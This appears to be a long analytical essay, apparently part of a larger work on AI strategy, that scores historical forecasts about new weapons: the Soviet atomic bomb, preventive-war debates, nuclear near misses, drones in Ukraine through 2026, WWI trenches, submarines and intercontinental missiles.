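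At the time, estimates of how many atomic bombs a war would take varied widely. William Laurence, a science reporter at the New York Times, allowed one for each of the forty Soviet cities with more than 200,000 people and ten more for the larger cities and the oil fields, for a total of fifty. Hessler (1949), in *The A-Bomb Won't Do What You Think!*, cited an estimate that destroying all the cities of a major enemy would take 6,500. Scientific American's *A U. S. Physicist's Reply to Professor Blackett* (1949) argued that a sudden air attack on military targets would decide any future war. *The Bomb and Blackett*, a review in World Politics, accused Blackett of letting his political sympathies warp his reasoning.

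Blackett was closer to the truth about 1949 than his critics acknowledged. That May, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. They estimated that it would kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Blackett misjudged where the technology was heading. The United States had about 50 bombs in mid-1948 and more than 2,000 by 1955, and hydrogen bombs made his figure of 3,250 tons per bomb obsolete. Even if a decisive attack did take thousands of 1948 bombs, arsenals reached that level of destructive power within a decade.

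### When the Soviet Union would have the bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, just over four years after the first American test. This was the clearest check on anyone's judgement about the new weapon, because the forecasters had given dates for it.

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists in charge of American war research, told the Secretary of War in September 1944 that any country with good technical resources could reach America's position in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years. Late in 1945 he told a public meeting that the bomb was a problem for our grandchildren. When someone pointed out that the project's scientists disagreed, Groves replied that they did not understand the problem, which he said was one of engineering. A vice-president of General Electric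 said that no other country had the wealth, materials and industry to build a bomb.

Brodie rejected Groves's argument and expected the Soviet Union, and probably other countries, to be capable of making bombs in quantity within five to ten years. The official American report on the project had described five workable ways of producing the material for a bomb, so another country could choose one and skip the rest. It would also know from the start that success was possible. A naval officer from Los Alamos had tried to impress an audience with the difficulties by describing a problem that the laboratory solved only because one scientist misunderstood another. Brodie replied that America could hardly base its security on the hope that foreign scientists would never have a similar accident.

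| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Others could catch up in three or four years |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | Monopoly lasts no more than a few years |
| Groves | 1945 | Up to twenty years |
| Brodie | February 1946 | Production in quantity by 1951–56 |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | July 1949 | Mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest |

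Bush, Conant, the Chicago scientists and Brodie were about right on how soon another country would build an atomic bomb. Brodie also guessed that the country would choose plutonium, as the Soviet Union did. By common estimates, the Soviet Union had several dozen bombs by 1952. On September 20, 1949, the CIA repeated its forecast that the first Soviet bomb would come in mid-1953. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier, and an American aircraft had already collected radioactive debris from the test.

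Some of the accurate forecasters were also lucky, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb. Historians usually think this saved a year or two. Groves's estimate depended partly on his belief that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore, but it found more than he expected in its own territory and in the parts of Europe it occupied. Few people knew more than Groves about how to manufacture a bomb, so ignorance of the technology cannot explain his error. He seems to have been so impressed by how difficult the work had been for his own organisation that he underrated everyone else.

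### World government or preventive war

Many of the scientists who had been right about the bomb thought only drastic political change could prevent a catastrophe. The title of *One World or None*, a bestselling 1946 collection with chapters by Einstein, Oppenheimer, Bohr and Szilard, expressed this view. Harold Urey, a chemist who had led part of the bomb project, reportedly said that an enemy could leave America defenseless by placing a bomb in a trunk at each of twenty railway stations. Brodie replied that if the police found one trunk, the whole plot would fail and the victim would have clear warning. He also complained that the campaigners for world government argued "do this or else", which left no room to ask whether it was feasible.

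Governments did not create a world state, and no nuclear war has followed so far. Most of the scientists gave no date, so events have not refuted them, but those who expected disaster within a few years were wrong. The scientists were more accurate about the arms race, which Bohr and the Chicago group predicted before most diplomats knew that the bomb existed.

A few people who thought a nuclear war was coming preferred to act before the Soviet Union was ready. The philosopher Bertrand Russell said several times between 1945 and 1948 that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. Newspapers reported a talk he gave in November 1948 as a call to attack. Russell later denied ever having favoured preventive war, but then admitted in a 1959 television interview that he had. Scholars still disagree about what he meant. Ray Perkins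 argues that Russell wanted to threaten war and expected the threat to work, while Douglas Lackey doubts that this clears him of supporting preventive war. On either reading, Russell was prepared to risk a war to avoid a worse one later.

John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the Nagasaki bomb and helped found game theory, was blunter. An obituary in Life magazine quoted him as saying about bombing the Russians, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The quote is second-hand, but it fits what colleagues said of his views around 1950.

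Some officers agreed. Groves wrote in January 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" America would destroy any unfriendly country's atomic plants before they could become a threat. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. A few days later Orvil Anderson, the general who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could break up Russia's atomic bases in a week if ordered to. The Air Force suspended Anderson, and Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

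American leaders had practical as well as moral reasons for refusing to attack the Soviet Union first. NSC 68, a strategy paper that Truman's advisers wrote in April 1950, considered such an attack and rejected it. The advisers doubted that bombing would make the Soviet Union surrender, expected its army to overrun much of Europe and Asia in response, and thought that many Americans would find such a war repugnant. Blackett and the Harmon committee had reached similar conclusions about the bomb's limits.

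Eisenhower came back to the question as president. In a September 1953 note to his Secretary of State, he wondered whether a ruinous arms race might one day oblige America to start a war at the best available moment. The following spring, a study group for the Joint Chiefs of Staff raised the idea of deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet hydrogen bomb became a serious threat. That June, Eisenhower asked a group of officers what anyone would do with a ruined territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok. By the end of the year, he had approved a policy that ruled out preventive war.

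The American nuclear monopoly is an important case for the argument about AI because a leading state alone had a weapon that looked decisive, saw a hostile rival catching up and still did not attack. But in those years the United States had few bombs and no good way to protect Western Europe. Its restraint is therefore weaker evidence of how a government would act if it thought it could win quickly and with little harm to itself.

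### How much was luck

Brodie's forecast looks excellent because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the world has arguably been very lucky at times. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American destroyers dropped small charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By several accounts, the exhausted captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped to calm him. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, decided that the system had malfunctioned, partly because a real attack would have used many more.

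The chance of the luck holding is easy to work out if the risk is the same every year. At least two states have had the bomb for 77 years, so the chance of no nuclear war in that time would have been:

- 0.95^77 ≈ 2 percent, if the yearly risk was 5 percent
- 0.99^77 ≈ 46 percent, if it was 1 percent
- 0.999^77 ≈ 93 percent, if it was 0.1 percent

The record is strong evidence against those who thought nuclear war was imminent. It does little to distinguish an annual risk of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent, although at 1 percent a year, a nuclear war within a century would be more likely than not. Freedman and Michaels are similarly cautious, writing that the record suggests, but cannot prove, that fear of nuclear disaster has made governments careful. Statistical comparisons of states with and without nuclear weapons face further problems.

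The near misses also expose a gap in Brodie's reasoning. He explained why a government that weighed the costs would not choose to attack, and he thought a grave dispute would come before any war, but he said little about dangers such as a frightened captain or a faulty satellite. In 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev behaved much as his argument implied, both making concessions to avoid a war neither could win. The actions of Arkhipov and Petrov are weaker evidence for his argument, because a different officer on duty might have acted differently.

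Another security specialist, the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter, made part of this objection in the late 1950s. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, he argued that deterrence was not automatic and that the balance was precarious. American bombers at bases near the Soviet Union might not survive a surprise attack, so the United States had not met the condition Brodie set in 1946. Missile submarines later did much to fix this weakness, and deterrence worked partly because specialists kept looking for ways it could fail.

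### Comparing specialists and technologists

Officers and officials judged technical capability less accurately than physicists did. Leahy thought the bomb would not work, Groves thought the Soviet Union would need up to twenty years to build one, and the CIA's predicted date for the first Soviet bomb was almost four years too late. Physicists also made mistakes. Rutherford dismissed atomic power, and Frisch and Peierls estimated that a bomb would need only about a pound of uranium-235. But Bush, Conant and the Chicago scientists were about right on the most important date, that of the first Soviet bomb. Brodie did as well as they did by taking the physicists' facts seriously and checking their reasoning.

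Neither physicists nor security experts were clearly better at predicting how the bomb would change fighting. Nimitz expected a counter-weapon to emerge, as had happened with past weapons, and Tatom played down the blast, but Blackett, a physicist, also treated the bomb as a larger version of earlier weapons. Frisch and Peierls saw its value as a counter-threat in 1940, while Oppenheimer called it an aggressor's weapon in 1945. Viner and Brodie gave the fullest account of why a state might acquire the bomb as a deterrent rather than for use.

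The best security specialists judged how nuclear weapons would affect war better than the most prominent technologists did, though luck may have made their judgment look better than it was. Viner and Brodie thought that mutual fear could keep the peace between rival states. Many physicists thought that only a world government could, and von Neumann wanted an immediate preventive war against the Soviet Union. A military career did not reliably prevent von Neumann's mistake, since officers such as Anderson also made it.

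## Drones in Ukraine and who foresaw their effect

Scholars and officers published opposite predictions about drones shortly before and after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The war tested these predictions quickly, whereas some forecasts about nuclear weapons are still untested after eighty years. The sceptics were mostly right about the large drones they had studied. Small, cheap drones then changed the fighting far more than the sceptics expected, though not in the direction early enthusiasts had predicted.

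### Predictions from 2020 to 2023

In the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan defeated Armenia in a 44-day war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that both claimed. Armenia lost about a third of its tanks, and Azerbaijan released many videos of its Turkish-made TB2 drones hitting Armenian trucks, guns and soldiers. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama wrote that drones would change the nature of land power. A German defence institute concluded that Germany's army would have had little chance against an enemy armed like Azerbaijan.

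Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) collected such claims in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* and tested three of them. Enthusiasts thought drones would help attackers, because drones are hard to detect on radar, and weak states, because drones are cheap. Some also expected close combat to disappear, because drones strike from a distance.

Calcara and his four co-authors, all security specialists, rejected all three claims. They argued that since the 1960s, a missile battery that can find an aircraft has had a good chance of destroying it. An attacker must therefore stay hidden, jam the defender's radars or destroy them first. The defender has to hide too, because a radar that searches the sky gives away its own position. They call this the hider-finder competition. A large drone does badly in this competition on its own. It needs decoys, jamming, other aircraft and well-trained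 people, which strong armed forces are more likely to have.

In their view, Azerbaijan won with extensive Turkish help against an enemy that lacked layered air defences and moved troops in the open by day. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces troops marched for five days through forests and ravines to take the town of Shusha, whose capture decided the war. They then fought street by street in fog that kept the drones out of the battle.

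Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, made a broader case for continuity in warfare. His August 2023 Military Times article *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, a short version of his essay *Back in the Trenches*, compared losses in Ukraine with those in the world wars. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half. But Germany's tank losses in 1943 alone, including replacements, equaled 113 percent of its starting stock, and few people concluded that the tank was obsolete.

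Biddle also estimated how deadly artillery had become now that drones could find its targets. The longer essay, which Vandenbroeck reprints in *The Ukraine Trenches*, gives the inputs. Biddle assumed that artillery caused 85 percent of Russian casualties, took Ukraine's count of 146,820 casualties in the first year, and divided by the number of rounds Ukraine had fired:

(0.85 × 146,820) ÷ 1,650,000 ≈ 0.076

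That is about eight casualties per hundred rounds, compared with two in the First World War and three in the Second. Biddle thought the rate had risen by about 0.05 a year since 1914. Extending that trend from 1945 gives nearly seven by 2022, so the rate in Ukraine was only slightly above the trend. He thought armies had kept losses down by spreading out, digging in and hiding. For example, a guided shell costing $100,000 is too expensive to fire at two soldiers in a foxhole, even if a drone has located them exactly.

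Biddle was answering people who saw a revolution in warfare in Ukraine, including T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine officer, and Eric Schmidt, later a co-author of Superintelligence Strategy. Schmidt said that drones would dictate and wage future wars. The military analyst David Johnson thought defence was again becoming the decisive form of war, nearly the opposite of what enthusiasts had concluded from Nagorno-Karabakh.

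### From the TB2 to seven million drones

Ukraine's TB2 drones destroyed a number of Russian vehicles and missile launchers in the first weeks of the invasion. Once Russia had organised its air defences, the TB2s could rarely fly near the front. Ukraine also wanted the Gray Eagle, a larger American drone, but a Ukrainian pilot cited by Lawfare put the chance of Russia shooting it down at 90 percent. *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare* (Calcara, Zaccagnini and colleagues, 2023) restated the case for scepticism about drones of this class, and the war has borne out that scepticism.

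Much smaller drones soon mattered more. Both armies first used small camera drones, many of them civilian models, to find targets for artillery. They then adopted first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target using live video from the drone's camera. Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has interviewed brigade staffs and observed units in Ukraine. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, writes that Ukraine relied so heavily on drones because its 2023 offensive had failed, it was short of soldiers, and politics in Washington had interrupted American aid. Drones were effective, and Ukraine could make them itself. By 2025 it had built what Watling calls a "wall of drones", a belt about 30 kilometres deep in which it could systematically attack Russian forces.

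Ukraine reportedly made and used four million drones in 2025 (Zagorodnyuk, 2026, *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*). LSE IDEAS (2026), a foreign policy centre at the London School of Economics, expected it to make seven million in 2026, up from almost none in 2022.

Each side has kept finding ways to stop the other's drones. CNAS (2024), which judged drones in Ukraine an evolution rather than a revolution, considered jamming the most effective defence. Both armies then began to control some drones through long fibre-optic cables that unwind behind them, leaving no radio link to jam. In February 2026 Ukraine managed to restrict Russia's use of Starlink, an American satellite internet service, for controlling long-range drones.

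Drones have also extended the war far behind the front. Russia launched more than 54,000 long-range drones at Ukraine in 2025, according to Kyiv Post, or about 150 a day. Ukraine shoots many of them down with mobile gun teams, helicopters and propeller aircraft. RUSI's Justin Bronk told Breaking Defense (2026) that such interceptors are much cheaper, though some drones will always get through.

Ukraine's own long-range drones face strong defences. According to a RUSI study described in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, only about 10 percent reach their targets, and attacking a well-defended target often takes more than a hundred drones. Those low odds for any single drone are consistent with the hider-finder argument. But an attack with a hundred cheap drones may still be worthwhile if ten of them hit. *Precise Mass in Action*,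 a study in the RUSI Journal, treats Ukraine's campaign as evidence that current drones can have a strategic impact.

Software now does some of the flying, though in April 2026 Zagorodnyuk still described autonomy's role as uneven. But LSE IDEAS cites an estimate that up to 80 percent of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability. Calcara and colleagues had also stressed the importance of skilled personnel, which many enthusiasts had neglected.

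### How analysts estimate the share of losses

In 2023 Biddle could reasonably assume that artillery caused 85 percent of Russian casualties. Most recent estimates give drones about that share:

- RUSI's *Europe and Ukraine* quotes Watling as attributing two-thirds of the Russian tanks, vehicles and other hardware destroyed in one year to drones.
- Latvian intelligence put drones' share of casualties on both sides at 70 to 80 percent, as AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026) reported.
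- Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, says that drone units make up 20 percent of Ukraine's forces and cause more than 80 percent of Russian casualties.
- Britain's defence secretary blamed drones for 96 percent of Russia's losses in March 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *96% of Russia's record March casualties were caused by drones* (2026).

Much of this evidence comes from the drones' own cameras. Ukrainian units submit video of their strikes for officials to check. Confirmed hits earn them points, which they can exchange for equipment. Osborne reports in *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes* that Ukrainian officials counted more than 800,000 targets hit by drones in 2025, or 80 percent of all targets their forces destroyed.

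This method probably gives drones too much credit, because artillery shells don't film their own strikes. If a mine stops a vehicle and a drone then burns it, the drone crew may get the points. Units also have a reason to claim doubtful hits. Field researchers can question the crews and compare records, but they too get most of their data from the Ukrainian side. Still, even if the true share is nearer 60 percent than 96, drones have replaced artillery as the deadliest weapon of the war.

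A larger share does not have to mean more casualties in total. Estimates in Euromaidan Press put Russian casualties at 430,000 in 2024 and 418,000 in 2025, a slight fall while Ukraine was making many more drones. Biddle's calculation can be repeated with drones in place of shells, using 80 percent as their share:

(0.80 × 418,000) ÷ 4,000,000 ≈ 0.084

That is again about eight casualties per hundred. The match is partly a coincidence, because some of the four million drones carried only cameras and others never reached the front. But it suggests that the typical drone is no deadlier than the typical shell was in 2022.

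A small attack drone costs a few hundred dollars, and its pilot can chase one person. Soldiers can no longer count on being too few to be worth a precision weapon, as they could when the alternative was a $100,000 shell. Cheap drones weakened this part of Biddle's reasoning the most. Russian losses have also risen since. Ukraine counted more than 54,000 in October 2026 (Cole, 2026, *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*), and *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an* (Saillofest, 2026) reported that losses had doubled in a year.

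### How fast the front has moved

Armies advanced much more slowly as drones spread, whereas they should have advanced faster if drones favoured attackers. The 2022 figures below come from Biddle's longer essay, and the later ones come from *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank that maps the front every day.

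| Period | Who advanced | Ground taken | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2022 | Russia | About 109,000 sq km | Over 3,600 sq km |
| September 2022 | Ukraine, near Kharkiv | About 6,000 sq km | About 200 sq km |
| 2025 | Russia | About 4,800 sq km | 13.2 sq km |
| January–April 2026 | Russia | About 350 sq km | 2.9 sq km |

At its 2025 pace, Russia would have needed more than 22 years to capture as much territory as it did in the first month of the invasion. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, found that Russia gained at most 4,800 square kilometres in the fourth year of the war, without breaking through the front line anywhere.

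By late 2026 the front was moving slightly in Ukraine's favour. According to ISW figures cited by Первак in *Війська РФ втрачають позиції на полі бою другий місяць поспіль*, Russia took about 140 square kilometres in October and lost 167. For November, ta3's *Moskva hlási len minimálne územné zisky* (2026) reported an AFP analysis in which Russia gained just under 20 square kilometres, but Костенко (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, reported a net Russian loss of 88. Small differences like this are hard to settle because the two armies' positions are now mixed across a wide strip, and analysts have to decide who holds it.

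Watling explains why attacks fail. Drones and other sensors reveal an attacking force while it is still assembling, which gives the defender time to lay mines in its path. Precision weapons then destroy the vehicles the attacker needs most, such as those that clear mines. Any troops who get through soon run short of supplies because the defender attacks the roads behind them. Infantry therefore advance in groups of one to five, which can survive but are too small to exploit a gap in the defences.

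Biddle instead argued that deep, well-prepared defences with reserves behind them have been hard to break for a century, with or without new weapons. When he wrote, the war had seen both quick advances and stalemates, so he was right to deny that technology had made attack impossible. His theory fits Russia's failure to break through in 2025 less well, because Ukraine was short of infantry and an attacker should have been able to break its thin lines. Drones are probably one reason Russia failed, although Watling also blames its poorly trained infantry.

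Events in Ukraine in 2026 gave some support to Biddle's view that armies adapt. Ukrainian forces destroyed Russian air defences, attacked supply roads more than 100 kilometres behind the front, and briefly controlled the air over small areas. In March their armoured vehicles got 19 kilometres past the positions where ISW had last seen Russian troops. ISW thought that in 2025 Ukraine could not even have brought such vehicles close to the Russian drone zone. Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026) describes a Ukrainian offensive later in the year, Operation Vivaldi, which pushed one Russian army back 12 to 15 kilometres over several months. That is a real gain, but armies in both world wars often covered as much ground in a day or two.

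### Scoring the predictions

The enthusiasts of 2020 were wrong that drones would favour attackers, and Calcara and colleagues were right to doubt it. Johnson's forecast of a return to defence was the most accurate on this point, at least until 2026. "Drones will transform war" is too vague a forecast to score, because two people could both make it and expect opposite effects.

The claim that drones would help the weak is partly true. Ukraine is the weaker side, and cheap drones helped it hold out when it was short of shells and soldiers. Calcara and colleagues had written that drones alone could not make up for an inferior army. The war has not tested that, because Ukraine also had Western artillery, air defences and intelligence. Kasapoglu points out in *Ukraine's Drone War* that Ukraine's drone industry also depends heavily on Chinese parts.

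Close combat continues in Ukraine. Infantry still hold the ground, and the shortage of them is one of the country's worst problems. Schmidt and Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in 2024 that future wars would no longer be about who could mass the most people. *U.S. National Security Policymakers Are Learning Some of the Wrong Lessons*, in the HKS Student Policy Review, disputes this claim, and the war in Ukraine suggests that Schmidt and Milley went too far. Schmidt's 2023 forecast about the importance of drones was much better, and he has since helped it come true. His company Swift Beat works with Ukraine on drones, including one that ISW credits with helping Ukraine to cut Russian supply roads, so he now also has a commercial interest in the subject.

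The sceptics' biggest error was in how they generalised. Calcara and colleagues limited their study, in a footnote, to drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms at take-off, but their title and conclusion were about drones in general. They also reasoned that because they had examined the wars with the heaviest use of drones, there was little reason to expect a transformation elsewhere. But drone use in those wars was tiny by later standards. They list 240 loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it) in Azerbaijan's arsenal. In 2025 Ukraine made that many drones about every half hour, though most were much smaller.

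This is close to the mistake AI-focused analysts attribute to security specialists, that of taking the most extreme past case as a guide to what is possible. Calcara and colleagues did warn that they had studied only current drones and that technology was changing fast. Their own account of air defence also gave a reason to think drones could get through. Long-range missiles generally cannot hit anything flying below about a kilometre, so defenders need separate short-range systems for low targets. No army had enough of these to stop thousands of small drones a day.

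Another security specialist, Hammes, had seen this possibility earlier. In a 2016 paper on small, smart and cheap weapons, he argued that the United States could not afford to keep relying on a few highly advanced ones. His argument largely fits what happened in Ukraine, though he also expected many states and even insurgents to strike across oceans, which has not happened in that war. Expertise in war did not determine who was right about drones. Hammes looked at what cheap parts would make possible, while Calcara and colleagues looked at how existing drones had performed.

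Some sceptics deny that much has changed. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites Amos Fox's argument that drones are strategically irrelevant because they cannot take or hold ground. Artillery cannot do so either, but a weapon that keeps the enemy from taking ground can decide a war. Zagorodnyuk offers a better test: whether armies that keep using the old methods still get the results they expect. Ukraine trained to concentrate armour, infantry and artillery for its 2023 offensive, and the offensive failed. By that test, drones have helped to change war, even though casualty rates and trenches look familiar.

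### The risk of a wider war

Some writers expected drones to make war more common. The political scientist Amy Zegart argued that states could "keep shooting forever" because they lose so few lives and spend so little money when they use drones. *Stabilità politica e instabilità militare* (2021), a paper for Italy's foreign ministry, questioned whether drones would bring a new era of instability, arguing that skill and air defence still decided who won.

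The war in Ukraine provides little evidence about whether drones cause wars. Russia invaded before small attack drones mattered, and its reasons were political. Drones may have made the war longer, since the Latvian report concluded that they reduce either side's chance of a strategic breakthrough. But Zegart's argument would require drones to have prolonged the war by keeping casualties low, and Russia alone has had about 400,000 people killed or wounded a year.

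The effect of drones on the risk of war with outside countries is harder to judge. In September 2025 nineteen Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and several NATO members sent aircraft in response. Drones make such incidents more frequent because they are cheap and carry no crew. But shooting one down kills no pilot, so each incident is less likely to start a war. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Suppose drones make incursions ten times as common. The total risk halves if each is a twentieth as likely to start a war as a crewed incursion, and doubles if each is a fifth as likely.

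Drones also let Ukraine strike deep inside Russia without Western missiles, whose use there had worried Western governments more. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than a hundred small drones into Russia in trucks and attacked bases that held bombers able to carry nuclear weapons. American officials estimated that the attack destroyed about ten aircraft. It makes Aschenbrenner's idea that small drones could sabotage a nuclear force more plausible. But Russia's missiles and submarines were untouched, so its ability to retaliate was never in doubt, and it did not respond with nuclear weapons.

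Other incidents have caused diplomatic trouble. Russia claimed that Ukrainian drones had targeted a residence of President Putin in December 2025, but ISW found its evidence unpersuasive. According to *Ukraine Update* (Hill 2026), President Trump twice asked Ukraine in the autumn of 2026 to stop hitting Russian refineries. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 2, 2026* (Noonan 2026) reported that the Kremlin publicly accepted in December 2026 that its long-range strikes might endanger foreign diplomatic missions. As of early December 2026, no such incident had brought NATO and Russia into direct war. That counts against the view that drones would quickly spread the fighting, but other things, including nuclear weapons, also restrained both sides.

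### How far one war can be a guide

Russia and Ukraine share a long land border, and neither controls the sky above the front. A war over Taiwan would begin across more than 100 kilometres of sea, which most FPV drones could not cross. Watling doubts that NATO should simply copy Ukrainian units, because those units are trying to wear down an attacker, while NATO would have to retake lost ground. Drones might matter less in a war where an air force could destroy their factories and control centres, or more in one where a military had to defend a few large ships.

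The war is better evidence about how quickly rivals catch up. Ukraine used drones to make up for its other shortages, and Russia reduced the advantage by copying Ukraine's methods. The lead has switched between them more than once. Aschenbrenner expects a lead in superintelligence to be much harder to offset. The drone war doesn't refute this, because both armies could buy similar motors, cameras and chips from China, while the most advanced AI might be much harder for a state to buy or copy. But anyone who expects a lasting lead should explain why a rival with everything at stake would fail to copy the technology.

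Economists call technologies with many uses, such as electricity and computers, "general-purpose". Drones combine several such technologies, including batteries, cheap cameras and wireless networks. Calcara and colleagues judged one kind of drone accurately but missed what people would soon build from the same parts. A security specialist who tests today's military AI and finds it disappointing could make the same mistake. The enthusiasts of 2020 correctly expected drones to matter a great deal but wrongly expected them to help the attacker.

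## Other weapons since 1899 and a count of all the cases

Aircraft, atomic bombs and drones are only three cases, so any pattern in them may be due to chance. Five more, from the trenches of 1914 to the cyberattacks of 2022, show more broadly who judged new weapons well. A banker and a novelist did better than most admirals and generals, and the engineer who ran America's wartime research made one of the best-known mistakes.

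### Trenches and the short war

Jan Bloch, who made his money in Polish banking and railways and had no military career, forecast a war of trenches in *Is War Now Impossible?* (1899). By his figures, which The Spectator saw no reason to doubt, the latest army rifle was five times as deadly as the one French soldiers carried in 1870, and the next would be forty times as deadly. Smaller bullets also let each man carry far more ammunition. He reasoned that troops would have to dig in to survive, and that attackers would die in such numbers that no commander could win a decisive battle. The war would then drag on until money and food ran out and political order collapsed.

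Most general staffs planned for the opposite. The French general Henri Bonnal predicted in 1906 that the next war would be won within a month. Van Evera (1984) writes in *Cult of the Offensive* that every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913, and that Europeans largely overlooked the lessons of the Boer and Russo-Japanese Wars about defensive firepower.

RealClearHistory's *Japan's Opening Volley* (2018) rejects simple ignorance as the explanation. European observers had watched the Japanese storm Russian trenches in 1904–05, and Japan had won. Japan suffered about 75,000 casualties in its victory at Mukden, but an officer could reasonably conclude that determined infantry could still take a trench if their country accepted the losses.

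Some soldiers foresaw that the next war could be long. Helmuth von Moltke, who had commanded Prussia's armies in their quick victories of 1866 and 1870, told the German parliament in May 1890 that nobody could gauge how long it would last. *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020) quotes his warning of new "Seven Years' Wars, even Thirty Years' Wars".

Bloch and Moltke were right about the fighting. About 27,000 French soldiers died on August 22, 1914, many of them in attacks. By the end of the year both sides had dug in along a line from the Swiss border to the sea. The spade had become as important as the gun, according to *The Great War* (2016). Attackers barely moved that line until 1918.

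Bloch's war forecast is harder to judge. He thought a war between great powers had become impossible except as suicide, yet governments started one and fought it for four years. Four empires did collapse, an outcome fairly close to the "catastrophe which would destroy all existing political organisations" that 1914-1918-online's *Imagined War* quotes from him.

### Submarines against merchant ships

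Admiral John Fisher, who had led the Royal Navy until 1910, wrote a memorandum in January 1914 about what a submarine could do when it met a merchant ship. He wrote that a submarine had no spare men to sail a captured ship home and could not escort her into port. If it surfaced to fire a warning shot, it revealed itself to a ship that might be armed. He concluded that "there is nothing else the submarine can do except sink her capture", so any navy that used submarines against trade would have to break international law. According to Hansard (1918), the memorandum went personally to the prime minister and to Winston Churchill, the minister for the Navy, but not to the Admiralty Board or the Committee of Imperial Defence.

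That July, Arthur Conan Doyle described the same danger in his short story "Danger!", in which a small country uses eight submarines to sink Britain's food ships and starve the British into making peace. The Strand Magazine printed experts' opinions alongside the story, and the Weekly Dispatch's *Stolen Blockade Plan* (1915) reprinted them. Admiral Compton Domvile doubted that submarines could stay at sea long enough without refuelling. Admiral W. H. Henderson thought a blockade would take far more submarines. Admiral Penrose Fitzgerald did not believe that any civilised nation would torpedo unarmed merchant ships, and Churchill had told Fisher much the same. But Admiral William Kennedy thought a few daring crews might do a lot of damage, and the sea writer Frank Bullen called the story "eminently probable".

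Germany began sinking merchant ships without warning in February 1915. *Danger! Conan Doyle and the Submarine* (Price, 1996) reports that in the worst month, April 1917, German submarines sank one in four ships entering the war zone, and Britain had six weeks' food left. Henderson was right about numbers, since Germany needed more than a hundred submarines to do this. Penrose Fitzgerald misjudged how people would behave, but he never denied that a torpedo could sink a steamer.

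People who predicted the submarine's importance made mistakes too. Fisher wrote that nobody could suggest any answer to submarine attacks on trade except reprisals, but from May 1917 the Navy sailed merchant ships in escorted convoys, which lost only about one ship in a hundred. In 1903 he said that the mere thought of a submarine among troopships made invasion impossible, and in 1913 a naval officer told Conan Doyle that submarines would destroy a fleet of troopships. But the British army crossed to France in August 1914 without losing a transport. Fisher also called the *M1*, a submarine with a battleship's 12-inch gun, the forerunner of the battleship of the future, but no navy built a fleet of such submarines.

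Conan Doyle even gave up his own forecast. In February 1915 he said the German blockade would be "murderous and unscrupulous but futile", and he told The New York Times that the real danger lay about five years ahead (*Doyle Doesn't Fear Submarine Raids*, 1915). Two years later, his original forecast had nearly come true.

Historians still argue about how far the Navy shared Fisher's views. The Menrva Books listing for a documentary history calls it a myth that British policymakers failed to expect submarine attacks on trade. Christopher Bell disputes the related claim that in July 1914 the Navy was about to undergo a revolution based on Fisher's ideas, according to the International Churchill Society's summary of his research (2014). In Bell's account, Churchill still wanted more battleships than Germany in the North Sea.

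### Missiles that could cross an ocean

Vannevar Bush, an engineer rather than a military officer, had been about right on how soon another country could build an atomic bomb, but he was too sceptical about missiles. In December 1945 he told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible today and will be impossible for many years". Gainor (2011), in *United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, describes the reasoning Bush gave in a 1949 book. Bush thought the German V-2, which carried a ton of explosive 200 miles, was near the limit for a single-stage rocket, and that adding stages would extend the range only at an "astronomical" cost. Because atomic bombs were scarce, he also thought nobody would trust one to a rocket that might miss.

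Accuracy was a serious problem. A V-2 landed within about ten miles of its target half the time. If the error grew in proportion to distance, a missile with a range of 5,000 miles would miss by:

(10 ÷ 200) × 5,000 = 250 miles

The Hiroshima bomb destroyed buildings within a mile or two, so Bush had a good case against a missile built with the technology and warheads of 1949.

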